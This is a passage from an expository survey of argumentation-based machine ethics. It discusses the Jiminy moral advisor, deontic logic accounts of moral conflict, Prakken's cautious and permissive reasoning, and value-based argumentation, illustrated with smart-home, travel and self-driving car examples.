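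Brewka's method also requires the set to be an extension of the original graph. Liao and colleagues drop this requirement because it can rule out every set, as another variant of the example shows. Without the GDPR norm there is no A6, and the preferred extensions before ranking are the same as at level two, where one recommends collecting and reporting and the other recommends protecting. After ranking, the only preferred extension recommends complying with the law and reporting the threat. No set is an extension of both graphs, so Brewka's method would give the speaker no recommendation.

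Level four can therefore recommend a position that was not among those tied. In this variant, it recommends complying with the law, which neither tied extension contained. That seems right if the ranking is legitimate, since the law was excluded only because A1 could not counter A5. Still, a stakeholder who agreed to let the advisor choose between two positions might be surprised to receive a third.

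### Why stakeholders cannot easily promote themselves

If compatibility were the only test, a stakeholder could gain priority by how it describes the situation. Suppose a smart speaker hears shouting during a football match. The law's norm classifies the shouting as an emergency, the user's norm classifies it as celebration, and the advisor ranks the law above the user in an emergency. If the table lists celebration as contrary to emergency, but not the reverse, the user's classification defeats the law's.

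One set contains the law's classification and the ranking that follows from it. Under that ranking, the law's classification outranks the user's, so the defeat between them reverses. The set is an extension of the redrawn graph and passes the compatibility test. This result is circular, because the law's classification prevails through a ranking that depends on that classification.

To prevent this, Liao and colleagues add a second condition. The advisor builds a smaller graph that contains only facts, classifications and rankings, with the defeats as they were before any ranking took effect. The part of the set in this smaller graph must be an extension of that graph. In the football example, the law's classification fails because the user's classification defeats it and nothing defends it. A set that meets both conditions is a priority extension, and the advisor looks for dilemmas only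 among priority extensions.

The second condition stops a stakeholder from promoting itself with a classification that loses, but a classification that ties still gives the stakeholder priority in one of the extensions. Liao and colleagues illustrate this protection with a contrary that works in one direction, as in the football example. If emergency and celebration are instead contrary to each other, the smaller graph has two preferred extensions, and one of them contains the law's classification and the resulting ranking. That extension is also compatible, so it is a priority extension.

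### What the advisor recommends when it finds no dilemma

When the advisor finds no dilemma at a level, it pools the obligations from the extensions. In the smoke example, this pooling mistakenly combines the alarm with the open windows, and the four levels do not detect this mistake.

At level one, the stakeholder under whose norms the smoke counts as a fire recommends the alarm, and the one under whose norms it counts as cooking fumes recommends opening the windows. There is no dilemma, so the advisor may stop and recommend both. At levels two and three, the two classifications defeat each other, but this again gives two extensions with one action each, so their union still contains both actions. Ranking the two stakeholders at level four could settle whether there is a fire, but an advisor that moves up only to resolve a dilemma never reaches level four.

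The advisor is stricter about facts than about obligations. In *The Jiminy Advisor: an extended abstract*, Liao and colleagues state that it accepts only facts and permissions that occur in every extension. In the smoke example, it therefore accepts neither that there is a fire nor that there are cooking fumes, even though these are the reasons for the two actions it recommends.

Stopping early can also preserve a recommendation that a later level would withdraw. If the table lists cooking fumes as contrary to fire but not the reverse, the classification as fire is defeated at level two, and the recommendation to raise the alarm is withdrawn. An advisor that stopped at level one would already have made that recommendation.

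Another problem is that contraries relate only two statements at a time. Suppose a household robot has enough battery for only two errands, and three extensions each contain an obligation to run a different errand. No two of the obligations are contrary, so the advisor finds no dilemma and recommends all three errands, even though the robot can run only two.

A designer could require that at least one extension contain all the recommended obligations. This would rule out the combination of the alarm and the open windows, though the advisor would then have to choose between them. It would not rule out every case like the robot's, because a single extension could contain all three errands. For those cases, the designer needs to check separately what the machine can do.

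### When the fourth level fails

The ranking may leave a tie in place if the advisor has no norm that ranks the stakeholders in question. A tie can also remain if two of the advisor's norms apply at once and give opposite rankings, which produces one priority extension for each ranking.

A conflict within one stakeholder's norms is harder to fix. If a user's norms require a device both to protect privacy and to report threats, and each obligation is contrary to the other, the two arguments come from the same stakeholder. The advisor ignores the stakeholder they share, which leaves nobody to rank, so even a complete list of priorities among stakeholders cannot break the tie. The designer would have to ask the user which norm matters more, or divide the user into several stakeholders, such as the members of the household.

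There may also be no set of arguments that passes both tests, and therefore no priority extension. This would happen in the football match example if the law's classification as an emergency defeated the user's classification as celebration, and the advisor ranked the user above the law in an emergency. Accepting the emergency would give the user priority. The user's classification would then defeat the law's, so there would be no emergency and no basis for the ranking. The advisor could not accept the celebration either, because without the ranking, the emergency defeats it.

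Liao and colleagues recognise that there may be several priority extensions or none, and leave it to future work to find conditions under which a given level resolves every dilemma. In the meantime, they suggest that the advisor could leave the available actions unrestricted and let the agent choose, or it could pass on the obligations from a maximal dilemma-free set of extensions, which they consider more biased but more constructive. The choice between the two may depend on the type of agent and the situation, and they give no definitive answer.

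The effect of letting the agent choose depends on the agent. Liao and colleagues describe two ways to install the advisor. It can advise a machine that can do its own moral reasoning, and that machine can then consider the dilemma further. Or it can act as a governor, which blocks the unethical actions of a machine that cannot reason morally. If the governor leaves all actions open, the machine's ordinary planner chooses whatever serves its task best, so moral constraints would not affect the choice in the cases that the stakeholders could not settle.

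The other suggestion still requires a choice. A dilemma-free set of extensions is maximal if adding any further extension would create a dilemma. At level three of the smart-speaker example, every two extensions clash, so each maximal set contains only one extension, and the advisor must still choose among three. More generally, if two extensions contain contrary obligations, no dilemma-free set contains both, so there are at least two maximal sets and someone has to pick one.

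In the extended abstract, Liao and colleagues mention a more decisive solution. The advisor operates only in morally sensitive situations that its designers have identified in advance, so the designers can also specify "ultimate defaults" for dilemmas that remain after level four. Liao and colleagues argue that using the advisor is still better than settling everything in advance without it, because stakeholders can change during a machine's lifetime. The advisor allows designers to add or remove stakeholders, and it records who supported which decision.

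Defaults would break the tie, but they would leave the decision to the designers. The stakeholders should therefore be able to inspect the defaults, just as they can inspect each other's norms.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses a default of this kind in a system that trains machines by reward and penalty. After the machine has acted, a component based on the Jiminy advisor examines each norm separately. If the arguments for applying the norm and for making an exception remain tied, the component uses a fixed ranking of stakeholders. If the ranking doesn't break the tie either, the component treats the norm as not applying, and the machine receives no penalty for breaking it.

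This procedure always returns a verdict on each norm, but it settles unresolved disputes in favour of the machine that broke the norm. That default may be acceptable for a taxi that stops briefly on the road, but it is harder to defend for a norm against serious harm, where a designer might prefer the opposite. Alcaraz also accepts the fixed ranking that Liao and colleagues tried to avoid, and leaves conflicts between different norms to the learning process.

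### Urgent and sensitive decisions

Each new level adds arguments or defeats, and the number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially. For urgent decisions, such as those of a self-driving car, Liao and colleagues propose an anytime algorithm. Such an algorithm can be interrupted at any moment and keeps improving its answer while it runs. The advisor would start at level one and move up until the deadline.

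They expect higher levels to generally give better recommendations and explanations. The smart-speaker example shows that the improvement need not be steady. If the deadline fell after level two, complying with the law would not be among the options, although it is part of the final recommendation. If it fell after level three, the speaker would have more options than after level two. There is a dilemma at all three levels, and the advisor's rule for making a recommendation applies only when there is none. An interrupted advisor would therefore also need one of the fallbacks.

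For sensitive decisions, Liao and colleagues suggest that the stakeholders could agree to accept the recommendation from the first level without a dilemma. The advisor would then rank stakeholders only when necessary, and it might also avoid combining one stakeholder's norms with a rival's. However, as with the smoke alarm, nobody may have challenged a mistaken classification at that level.

### Letting the stakeholders argue

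Stakeholders may have their own reasons to object to combining norms. Alcaraz points out that the advisor makes each stakeholder disclose everything in its norms. For a manufacturer, this could include confidential product details or agreements with other companies. Other stakeholders can also use the information against the one that supplied it, which gives everyone an incentive to disclose as little as possible.

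For example, the advisor built A6 by combining the manufacturer's norm about registration with the law's GDPR norm, and A6 attacks the manufacturer's own recommendation to collect data. If the manufacturer had left its norm out, A6 would not exist.

Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, identify the same weakness, which is that stakeholders have no control over how the advisor uses their norms. They propose a Dialogue Jiminy, in which software representatives called avatars debate what the machine should do. An avatar can make a claim, ask for a reason, give one, concede a point or retract a claim. The user's avatar might claim that the speaker should protect privacy and, when the manufacturer's avatar asks why, reply that the speaker collects user data. The manufacturer's avatar would then have to concede or give a counterargument, and it could choose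 which of its norms to reveal.

The University of Luxembourg is developing this idea in a project that runs from 2025 to 2028. The project page, *A DJ for Machine Ethics*, explains that real people cannot take part in the debate because the machine has no time to consult them. Each avatar would therefore have full control over how it represents its stakeholder.

The work plan in the University of Luxembourg's *Organization* includes a protocol for the debates, a study of the strategies that avatars might use, and language software that turns stakeholders' informal norms into formal rules and explains the outcome in plain English. The researchers intend to test both the original advisor and the new one on autonomous cars and food recommendation systems.

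The project held its opening meeting in December 2025, according to the University of Luxembourg's *Events*. In April 2026 its publication list (University of Luxembourg, *Publications*) contained only the 2023 paper on the original advisor, so there were no results yet on how often such debates end in agreement.

In the sketch by Pardo and colleagues, a recommendation succeeds when its supporters convince all their opponents to retract their attacks. Two avatars whose arguments defeat each other have no obvious reason to retract theirs, since each can answer the other's objection with its own. If neither concedes, the protocol will need a rule for ending the debate, such as a burden of proof on one side or a limit on the number of turns. That rule would break the tie, so the stakeholders would have reason to argue about it before any debate begins.

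## Cautious, permissive and disjunctive ways to read several extensions

If the Jiminy advisor's ranking does not settle a dilemma, several extensions remain, with none ranked above another. One can still ask what they require taken together. Philosophers and logicians worked on this question long before anyone designed a moral advisor, because people also have conflicting obligations.

In the parents-and-police graph, the two extensions share no obligation. A cautious reader, who accepts only what every extension contains, therefore concludes that the house has no duty and may do nothing. A permissive reader concludes that the house may follow either extension. A disjunctive reader concludes that the house has one duty, to alert the parents or the police.

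The cautious reading keeps only the obligations that the extensions share, and here there are none. The disjunctive reading also keeps only what the extensions share, but first adds whatever follows logically from each obligation. "Alert the parents or the police" follows from both "alert the parents" and "alert the police", so both extensions support it as a floating conclusion.

There is also a fourth reading, on which the house has both duties and will fail in one of them whatever it does.

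### Why logic had no room for two contrary duties

In deontic logic, the logic of obligation, ○A means "A ought to be the case". In the standard version, ○A rules out ○¬A, so two contrary obligations produce a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, including every other obligation. For example, if a house ought to alert the police and also ought not to, it follows that the house ought to flood the basement. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus call this result deontic explosion.

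In *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973), Bas van Fraassen objected to building a logic that makes moral conflict impossible. *On the Non-Neutrality of Deontic Logic* reconstructs his objection in two steps. The first is that metaethics should not exclude tenable ethical positions, and one such position is that some moral conflicts have no resolution. The "axiological thesis", roughly that what ought to be is whatever is best, rules such conflicts out, so it does not belong to metaethics. The second is that deontic logic should rest only on theses of metaethics, and so should not rest on the axiological thesis.

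Suppose, in line with the axiological thesis, that something ought to be the case if it holds in all of the best outcomes, and that two outcomes are tied for best. In one the house has alerted only the parents, and in the other only the police. Neither action occurs in both outcomes, but "the house has alerted the parents or the police" is true in both. Ranking outcomes this way therefore leads to the disjunctive reading, and anyone who thinks the house has two real duties needs a different foundation.

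### The conflict account

Van Fraassen's alternative starts from the imperatives in force, such as "alert the parents". The score of an outcome is the set of imperatives it fulfils. A statement A ought to be true if some outcome where A holds has a score that is not contained in the score of any outcome where A does not hold.

In the example, the outcome in which the house alerts only the parents fulfils the first imperative, and no outcome without that alert does. The house therefore ought to alert the parents, and by the same reasoning it ought to alert the police. It has no duty to do both, because no possible outcome includes both. It also has no duty to flood the basement, because for every outcome with a flood there is one without a flood that has the same score.

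In 1994 Horty connected van Fraassen's definition to default logic, a logic of rules that apply unless something blocks them. If each imperative becomes a default rule, an extension is a set of statements, rather than of arguments, containing as many imperatives as one can fulfil together and everything that follows from them. Van Fraassen's definition then amounts to accepting whatever belongs to at least one extension. The two agree because each requires A to follow logically from some set of imperatives that one can fulfil together.

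In 2003, Horty compared the conflict account with the disjunctive account. According to *Reasons as Defaults*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book on the subject, the conflict account derives an ought if at least one extension supports it, while the disjunctive account requires every extension to support it. Only the conflict account therefore allows moral conflicts.

The conflict account has to give up the commonly used principle that two duties combine into a duty to do both, but it cannot drop the principle altogether. Suppose Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative public service, and he also ought not to fight. He clearly ought to perform the alternative service, and reaching that conclusion requires combining the two duties.

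An obvious compromise is to combine duties only when one can fulfil them together. Van der Torre and Tan discuss this rule, which van Fraassen called consistent aggregation, and a problem that they name "Van Fraassen's paradox". Suppose the house ought to alert the police and ought not to alert the police. The trouble arises if the logic also allows one to weaken a duty, so that a duty to do one thing implies a duty to do that thing or another:

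1. The house ought to alert the police, so it ought to alert the police or flood the basement.
2. It ought not to alert the police. It can fulfil this duty together with the one in step 1, by flooding the basement, so the two combine.
3. The house therefore ought to flood the basement without alerting the police.

This is deontic explosion again. The conflict account avoids it because the duties in steps 1 and 2 come from different extensions. No extension contains both, so the explosion does not follow in any of them. In Smith's case, a single extension contains both duties, so the alternative service does follow. The account requires keeping track of which imperatives each duty came from. According to van der Torre and Tan, van Fraassen wondered whether he needed a language for referring directly to the imperatives.

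The same bookkeeping would help in the smoke example, where pooling leads the Jiminy advisor to recommend both sounding the alarm and opening the windows. On the conflict account, the house has a duty to sound the alarm and a duty to open the windows, but no duty to do both, because the two duties rest on conflicting views of what the smoke is.

### The disjunctive account

In *Moral conflict and its structure*, Brink (1994) defends the disjunctive reading. He distinguishes prima facie obligations, which hold unless something outweighs them, from all-things-considered obligations, which remain after weighing everything. A moral dilemma would be a conflict between two obligations of the second kind. If having two obligations implies an obligation to fulfil both, and nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, such a conflict leads to paradox. Brink also derives other paradoxes that he considers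 harder to escape.

On his solution, some conflicts are insoluble, but these are not dilemmas. When neither prima facie obligation outweighs the other, the agent's only all-things-considered obligation is to fulfil one or the other. This partly answers van Fraassen, since it allows for conflicts without a resolution, but it excludes the view that an agent who fulfils one obligation has done wrong by neglecting the other.

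Under the disjunctive account, two contrary obligations cannot both belong to every extension as long as the extensions are consistent, and if two obligations do belong to every extension, so does their combination. The account also yields the permissive reading if an action counts as permissible whenever there is no duty to refrain from it. The house may then alert the parents, because the first extension does not require it to refrain, and it may alert the police, because the second does not require it to refrain from that. It is not permitted to do nothing, since each extension requires one of the two alerts.

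The same definition of permission gives an awkward result on the conflict account. One extension implies that the house should not alert the parents, and the other implies that it should not alert the police. The house therefore has a duty to refrain from each action, and neither is permissible.

| Reading | What the house ought to do | If it alerts only the parents | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
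| Cautious | Nothing in particular | It breaks no duty | It breaks no duty |
| Permissive | Act on one of the extensions | It has made an allowed choice | It has left the allowed choices |
| Conflict | Alert the parents, and alert the police | It breaks one duty | It breaks two duties |
| Disjunctive | Alert the parents or the police | It breaks no duty | It breaks one duty |

The disjunctive account also has drawbacks. The law required the house to alert the police, but under this account the house can meet its whole duty without doing so. Adding stakeholders can weaken the duty further. If another stakeholder's norms produce a third extension, in which the house should lock the teenager in his room, locking him in also meets the duty.

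The permissive and disjunctive readings are more useful than the other two for a machine that has to act immediately, because they rule out doing nothing and leave a short list of actions. The conflict account doesn't help the machine choose, but it better records what the choice left undone. Under the conflict account, but not the disjunctive one, a house that has alerted the parents still hasn't met the law's norm, which could be a reason to explain the decision to the police later.

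### Cautious about beliefs, permissive about actions

The readings so far apply one standard to everything in the extensions. In *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning* (2006), Prakken proposes a cautious standard for beliefs and a permissive one for actions.

In his example, John, a lecturer, wants to finish a paper on Friday but has promised to give a talk that day in the remote town of Faraway. He can go by car or bus but cannot work in either. He sees no reason to prefer either the paper or the talk, so it seems rational for him simply to choose. Then his friend Bob tells him there is a train, on which he could work. His friend Mary warns him of a rail strike on Friday, but Bob does not believe there will be one, and John trusts them equally.

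Prakken thinks John should not plan on the train. John may choose between two desires because neither is the correct one. But whether the train will run does not depend on his choice, and believing Bob because it suits John's plans would be wishful thinking.

To build this into a definition, Prakken divides arguments into epistemic ones, about what is the case, and practical ones, about what to do. An argument with any practical step counts as practical. Practical arguments cannot defeat epistemic ones, so John's wish to work on the train is no evidence against a strike. The definition then has three steps:

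1. Find the grounded extension of the whole graph.
2. Remove every argument that is defeated by an epistemic argument, unless something in the grounded extension defeats that epistemic argument.
3. Find the preferred extensions of what remains.

The second step is cautious, since an objection about the facts disables its target unless John has an answer he must accept. The third step is permissive, because each preferred extension is an acceptable choice.

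### The travel case, step by step

Prakken tells the story in words only. Baroni and Giacomin, in *Some Considerations on Epistemic and Practical Reasoning in Abstract Argumentation* (2018), turn it into a graph with five arguments. Two are epistemic: there will be a strike, and there will be no strike. Three are practical: take the train, take the car, take the bus. In the simpler of their two versions, the train is so crowded that John could not work there either, which makes the three ways of travelling equally good. The attacks are as follows:

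- "Strike" and "no strike" attack each other.
- "Strike" attacks "train".
- "Train", "car" and "bus" all attack one another.

Under ordinary preferred semantics, an extension contains either "strike" or "no strike". With "strike", the train is out, and John can take the car or the bus. With "no strike", he can take any of the three. The train needs "no strike" in its extension because it cannot counterattack "strike" itself. This gives five preferred extensions:

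- {strike, car}
- {strike, bus}
- {no strike, train}
- {no strike, car}
- {no strike, bus}

The train is therefore on the list, provided that John also adopts the belief that makes it available.

Grounded semantics gives John nothing, because every argument in the graph has an attacker.

Prakken's definition begins with this empty extension. It defeats nothing, so both epistemic arguments can still remove the arguments they attack in the second step. "Strike" removes "no strike" and "train", and "no strike" removes "strike". Only "car" and "bus" remain. They attack each other, so the preferred extensions are {car} and {bus}. John may drive or take the bus, and he holds no view about the strike.

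If the railway company confirms that trains are running, and nobody disputes the announcement, the grounded extension contains an answer to Mary's warning, and John can choose the train, the car or the bus. If the company instead confirms the strike, he can choose only the car or the bus, the same as when he was unsure. An unanswered rumour therefore excludes an action just as an established fact does. This is harmless when the bus is just as good, but it could be serious if the excluded action were the only one that could save a life.

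### A game for testing one option

Prakken rejects the simpler method of settling the beliefs first, adding them to the facts, and then choosing an action, because practical reasoning often determines which beliefs are relevant. For example, John has no reason to think about rail strikes until he considers going to Faraway. Prakken therefore also provides a game in which a player called PRO defends one option against a player called CON, and they consider the strike only if one of them raises it.

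Suppose PRO proposes the train. CON replies that there will be a strike, PRO replies that there will not, and CON repeats that there will. PRO may not repeat an argument in defence of a belief, so PRO has no move left and loses. If PRO proposes the car instead, CON can suggest the bus, and PRO can answer by proposing the car again. CON may not repeat the bus in the same exchange but can try the train. PRO again answers with the car, and CON runs out of moves.

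The defender must break a deadlock when the dispute is about beliefs, but the challenger must break it when the dispute is about actions. Prakken proves that PRO can always win with an option exactly when that option belongs to one of the extensions in his definition.

Amgoud, Devred and Lagasquie-Schiex (2008), in *A constrained argumentation system for practical reasoning*, take the opposite approach and evaluate beliefs, desires and plans together under one semantics. They allow an extension to include a plan for a desire only if it also includes an argument that the desire is justified. They worry that, with separate stages, the first stage may select an unachievable desire at the expense of one the agent could have fulfilled. This is a good reason to consider everything at once, but it does not require applying the same standard to everything. Prakken's game also handles beliefs and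 actions in a single procedure, and it keeps the train off the list while it is uncertain whether the train is running.

### When every option rests on a disputed fact

The argumentation researcher Trevor Bench-Capon objected that if all of an agent's options depend on disputed beliefs, the definition removes all of them, and it seems the agent cannot rationally do anything. Prakken discusses this objection at the end of his paper.

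The smoke example has this form because each action depends on a disputed view of what the smoke is. If the dispute is factual, Prakken's definition removes both views and both actions, so the house has no recommendation. That is unsafe if there may be a fire, and so is the Jiminy advisor's answer.

Prakken considers two solutions. The first is for John to calculate the expected utility of each option, which is the value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. Prakken accepts that this may be sound when all the uncertainties and values can be quantified. But the calculation hides the reasoning about whether the train will run, and people often have only partial, non-numerical information. The second is to show the user every option that at least one extension supports and let the user choose. Prakken grants that this may be best in some contexts, but thinks it blurs the difference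 between conflicts about facts and conflicts between actions. When the facts are in dispute, it makes sense to investigate, and John could phone the railway company. When actions conflict, there is no truth to discover, and "an arbitrary choice between credulously acceptable alternatives is perfectly rational".

These replies explain why Prakken prefers his definition to the alternatives, but they do not resolve Bench-Capon's case, because a house that detects smoke may not have time to investigate. Prakken does not claim that his definition suits every situation. He recommends it for contexts such as law, where someone must prove the facts but the proven facts may have alternative legal consequences. A court also has a default for when the proof fails, usually that the defendant goes free. A machine would need a similar default for each kind of decision, and when it detects smoke, the default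 should probably be to sound the alarm.

The definition also favours options that rest on few factual assumptions. "Do nothing" often has no factual premise that anyone could dispute, so it remains accepted when the argument for intervening does not. A stakeholder can therefore block an intervention by raising a doubt that nobody can answer. For example, a manufacturer that does not want its speaker to report threats could supply an argument that the microphone may have misheard, which would remove the obligation to report.

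### A better option that may not exist

In Baroni and Giacomin's other version of the graph, John can work on the train, so the train is better than the car or the bus. Its argument attacks theirs, and they do not attack back. The grounded extension is still empty, and Prakken's definition still removes the train and offers the car or the bus. (Without Mary's warning, the only preferred extension would contain "no strike" and "train".)

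Baroni and Giacomin compare Prakken's approach with a method that divides the graph into an epistemic part and a practical part. The method applies grounded semantics to the epistemic part and preferred semantics to the practical part, and it passes unresolved doubts from one to the other. An argument can be accepted, rejected or undecided. Prakken deletes the train because its availability is uncertain, whereas this method keeps it in the graph as undecided.

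When the three options are equally good, the two methods agree. The car can counterattack the train and the bus, so John may choose it, and the same holds for the bus. When the train is better, the car cannot counterattack it. Baroni and Giacomin's method cannot accept the car while the train is undecided, so it leaves all five arguments undecided. Baroni and Giacomin prove that their method is always at least as cautious as Prakken's, meaning that some extension of Prakken's contains everything theirs accepts.

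They concede that this outcome may seem undesirable but think it fits the direction of the attacks more closely. If John settles for the bus, he gives up an option that may be available and would be strictly better. That is a sensible reason to wait if he can phone the railway company before Friday. If he has to leave now, an undecided result means he misses the talk, which is worse than a bus ride without work. An advisor could run both methods and treat a difference between their results as a sign that a fact is worth checking while there is time.

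Baroni and Giacomin describe Prakken's proposal for practical arguments as "selecting a preferred extension at random", which goes further than Prakken does. His definition returns all the acceptable extensions and leaves the choice to the agent. An arbitrary choice need not be random, since John could always take the bus out of habit. Whether a machine has a moral reason to draw lots is a separate question.

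The odds in a random draw between extensions would also depend on how the designer describes the options. With one extension for the car and one for the bus, each has a chance of one half. If the designer replaces the car with "car by the motorway" and "car by the coast road", the chance that John drives rises to two thirds, because two of the three extensions now involve the car. Drawing from the five ordinary preferred extensions would give the car and the bus two fifths each and the train one fifth, although John has learned nothing about how likely the strike is. A designer who wants a fair draw should therefore draw between actions rather than between extensions.

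### Is harm a matter of belief or of choice?

Prakken leaves open which statements are epistemic and which are practical, because that depends on the system one applies his definition to. The distinction is easy to draw in John's case but much harder for a moral advisor, whose arguments often depend on whether something counts as harm, abuse or an emergency.

Suppose a smart home knows that a teenager has been smoking. One stakeholder argues that telling his parents would harm him and that the house should keep quiet, while another argues that it would not harm him and that the house should tell them. The house could also speak to the teenager first, which does not depend on either view. It can take only one of these three actions.

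If claims about harm are epistemic, the two views of harm remove each other and the actions that depend on them. Only speaking to the teenager remains, so the house has a clear recommendation. If the claims are practical, nothing is removed and there are four preferred extensions: one for telling the parents, one for keeping quiet, and two for speaking to the teenager (one with each view of harm). The three actions are then tied. The stakeholders' norms are the same in both cases, so whoever classifies the claims as epistemic or practical decides whether there is a tie.

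Part of the problem disappears if one separates norms from claims about norms. Prakken draws this distinction when discussing another of Bench-Capon's examples. If John tends to achieve his goals and his goal is to finish his paper, it seems to follow that he will finish it, which would derive a fact from a goal. Prakken replies that the second premise is really the epistemic belief that John has adopted the goal. Similarly, "the law here classifies this as harm to a minor" is a claim about the law. A lawyer could check it, and the cautious standard suits it. Even if the claim is true, it does not follow that the classification is right or that it should guide the house.

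Prakken's reason for the two standards can support either one for the evaluation that remains. He allows arbitrary choice where there is no truth to find. If moral claims can be true or false, as moral realists believe, then choosing freely between "harm" and "no harm" looks like John's decision to believe Bob. But John can phone the railway company, while the house has nobody to ask who could settle what harm is. Prakken's legal example leans towards allowing free choice, since it demands proof only of the facts and allows alternative normative consequences.

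Under the cautious standard, any stakeholder with a defensible view of harm can block every action that depends on the opposite view. Under the permissive standard, the house could decide one evening that telling the parents is harmful and the next evening that it is not, with equal justification both times. The Jiminy advisor follows neither standard consistently, since it can recommend an action without accepting the classification behind it. A designer who adopts Prakken's definition has to label each classification before the machine is used, and the stakeholders have as much reason to examine those labels as to examine the norms.

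## Ranking extensions by the values they serve

Prakken allows an agent to choose freely between actions when there is no truth to discover. A designer may still want a reason for the choice, and can find one in the values behind the arguments. A value is something an argument promotes or protects, such as life, privacy or obedience to the law. A program can use a ranking of values to cancel some attacks before it computes the extensions, or to compare the extensions afterwards.

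### Cancelling attacks

*Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2002; journal version 2003) cancels attacks between arguments. It starts from a debate about income tax. One person wants to raise the tax to promote equality, and another opposes this because enterprise deserves a reward. Their arguments attack each other, but neither person has to give way. Each can accept that the other has a good argument and still hold that their own value matters more.

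Bench-Capon assigns a value to each argument and adds a ranking of the values. Argument A defeats argument B if A attacks B and B's value does not rank above A's. An attack therefore succeeds if both arguments serve the same value, or if neither value ranks above the other. The program deletes the attacks that fail and computes the extensions of the remaining graph.

In the parents-and-police graph, suppose that alerting the parents serves family responsibility and alerting the police serves legality. If legality ranks higher, the argument for the parents no longer defeats the argument for the police, and the only preferred extension is {alert the police}. If family responsibility ranks higher, the only preferred extension is {alert the parents}.

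A ranking of values belongs to an audience, the person or group the arguments are addressed to. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) defines an audience as a partial order of the values, which may leave some pairs unranked, and a specific audience as a total order, which ranks every pair. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it is in the preferred extension under every order, subjectively acceptable if it is there under only some orders, and indefensible if it is there under none. Alerting the parents and alerting the police are both only subjectively acceptable.

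An argument can be objectively acceptable even in a cycle of attacks. Suppose L₁ attacks L₂, L₂ attacks P, and P attacks L₁, where L₁ and L₂ serve life and P serves property. Without values, the only preferred extension is empty. If property ranks higher, L₂'s attack on P fails, so nothing defeats P. If life ranks higher, P's attack on L₁ fails, so L₁ defeats L₂, P's only attacker. A reasoner must therefore accept P under both rankings.

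### Why a complete ranking leaves one extension

There is exactly one preferred extension if the ranking places every value above or below every other (a strict total order) and there is no cycle of attacks among arguments that all serve the same value.

This is because, under such a ranking, an argument never defeats one that serves a higher value. The value therefore never rises along a cycle of defeats, and it cannot fall either, because the cycle returns to its starting point. Every argument in the cycle must then serve the same value, which the second condition excludes. The graph of defeats therefore has no cycles, and by Dung's theorem it has a single extension. Baroni and Giacomin note that this extension is both grounded and preferred.

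Each condition excludes some real ties. If the ranking leaves legality and responsibility unranked, the arguments for the police and the parents still defeat each other. If a rescue robot can carry only one of two injured people, the arguments for carrying each person both serve life, so no ranking of values can decide between them. Bench-Capon calls an even cycle of this kind a dilemma in which we "must choose between two alternatives on no rational grounds". He is uncomfortable with such cycles once the graph includes values, and *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* excludes them by definition, which simplifies the mathematics but does not settle which person the robot should carry.

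Ranking values also doesn't resolve disputes about facts. Bench-Capon treats a factual argument as free of values and able to defeat any other argument. If one source reports a rail strike and another denies it, their arguments still defeat each other whatever the audience values.

### Hal and Carla

Bench-Capon's main example shows values breaking a tie. Hal, who has diabetes, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he falls into a coma, he enters Carla's house while she is out and uses some of hers. Four arguments bear on whether he was justified and whether he owes her anything:

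- Necessity (life): a person may use someone else's property to save their own life.
- Compensation (property): a person who infringes someone's property rights should pay compensation.
- Poverty (life): nobody should die because they are too poor to pay.
- Theft (property): even starvation does not excuse theft.

Compensation attacks necessity, poverty attacks compensation, theft attacks poverty, and necessity attacks theft. These attacks form an even cycle with two preferred extensions, {necessity, poverty} and {compensation, theft}. If life ranks above property, only {necessity, poverty} remains, and Hal owes nothing if he cannot pay. If property ranks above life, only {compensation, theft} remains, and Hal is at fault if he cannot pay.

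The result changes if Carla also has diabetes and may need the insulin herself. Bench-Capon adds an argument that Hal endangers her life, which attacks necessity. Compensation counters this argument, because Hal could replace what he took. Another new argument, that nobody should save their own life by endangering someone else's, attacks poverty and is itself attacked by necessity. The argument for compensation is now in the preferred extension under both rankings. Bench-Capon concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he can replace it before Carla needs it.

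This happens because the new objections also serve life, in this case Carla's. Ranking life above property protected Hal's arguments only from objections about property. Bench-Capon's general advice is that debaters who want to make an argument indefensible should attack it with one that serves the same value.

That advice would also help a stakeholder manipulate a moral advisor. A manufacturer that opposes calling the police could label its objection as one about legality rather than privacy, and no ranking of values would then cancel its attack on the law's argument. Someone else should therefore check any labels that stakeholders give their own arguments.

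### A car in a tunnel

Jeromela's 2019 thesis, *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (published online in 2023), applies the method to a self-driving car in the right lane of a tunnel. In the left lane, a motorcycle is followed by a car whose drunk driver suddenly swerves into the right lane. If the self-driving car continues straight, its passenger and the drunk driver will die. If it turns left, it will save them both but kill the motorcyclist.

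Jeromela uses the ethical theories of consequentialism and deontology as the values. In the thesis, consequentialism requires the action with the best outcome, which means the fewest deaths, and deontology forbids actions that are wrong in themselves.

| Argument | Value | Claim | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Deontology | The car should never take an action that kills someone | b |
| b | Consequentialism | The car should change lanes if fewer people will die | a, e |
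| c | Deontology | Staying in the lane also causes a death, the passenger's | a |
| d | Deontology | Letting the passenger die is less bad than killing the motorcyclist | c |
| e | Consequentialism | The car should put its passenger first, or people will not buy such cars and the roads will stay dangerous | d |
| f | Consequentialism | If the drunk driver survives, he may cause another accident | b |
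| g | Consequentialism | That danger is uncertain, but the motorcyclist's death is certain | f |

If deontology ranks first, b's attack on a and e's attack on d fail. Nothing then defeats d, so d defeats c and a is accepted. Argument a defeats b, so nothing defeats e. The preferred extension is {a, d, e, g}, and the car stays in its lane. If consequentialism ranks first, a's attack on b fails and g defeats f. Argument b is therefore accepted and defeats a and e. The preferred extension is {b, d, g}, and the car changes lanes. Arguments d and g are objectively acceptable because they appear in both extensions, and c and f are indefensible because they appear in neither.

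If one ignores the values and keeps all the attacks, the graph has only one preferred extension, {b, d, g}. Argument a cannot belong to any admissible set, because only d defends it against c, only b defends d against e, and b attacks a. Ranking deontology first therefore overturns the graph's recommendation rather than breaking a tie.

The extension {a, d, e, g} is also odd. Argument a is for keeping the car in its lane, where the passenger will die, while e is for putting the passenger first. Both belong to the extension because neither attacks the other. Jeromela acknowledges that the deontological arguments could reasonably attack e, but omits these attacks to keep the graph manageable.

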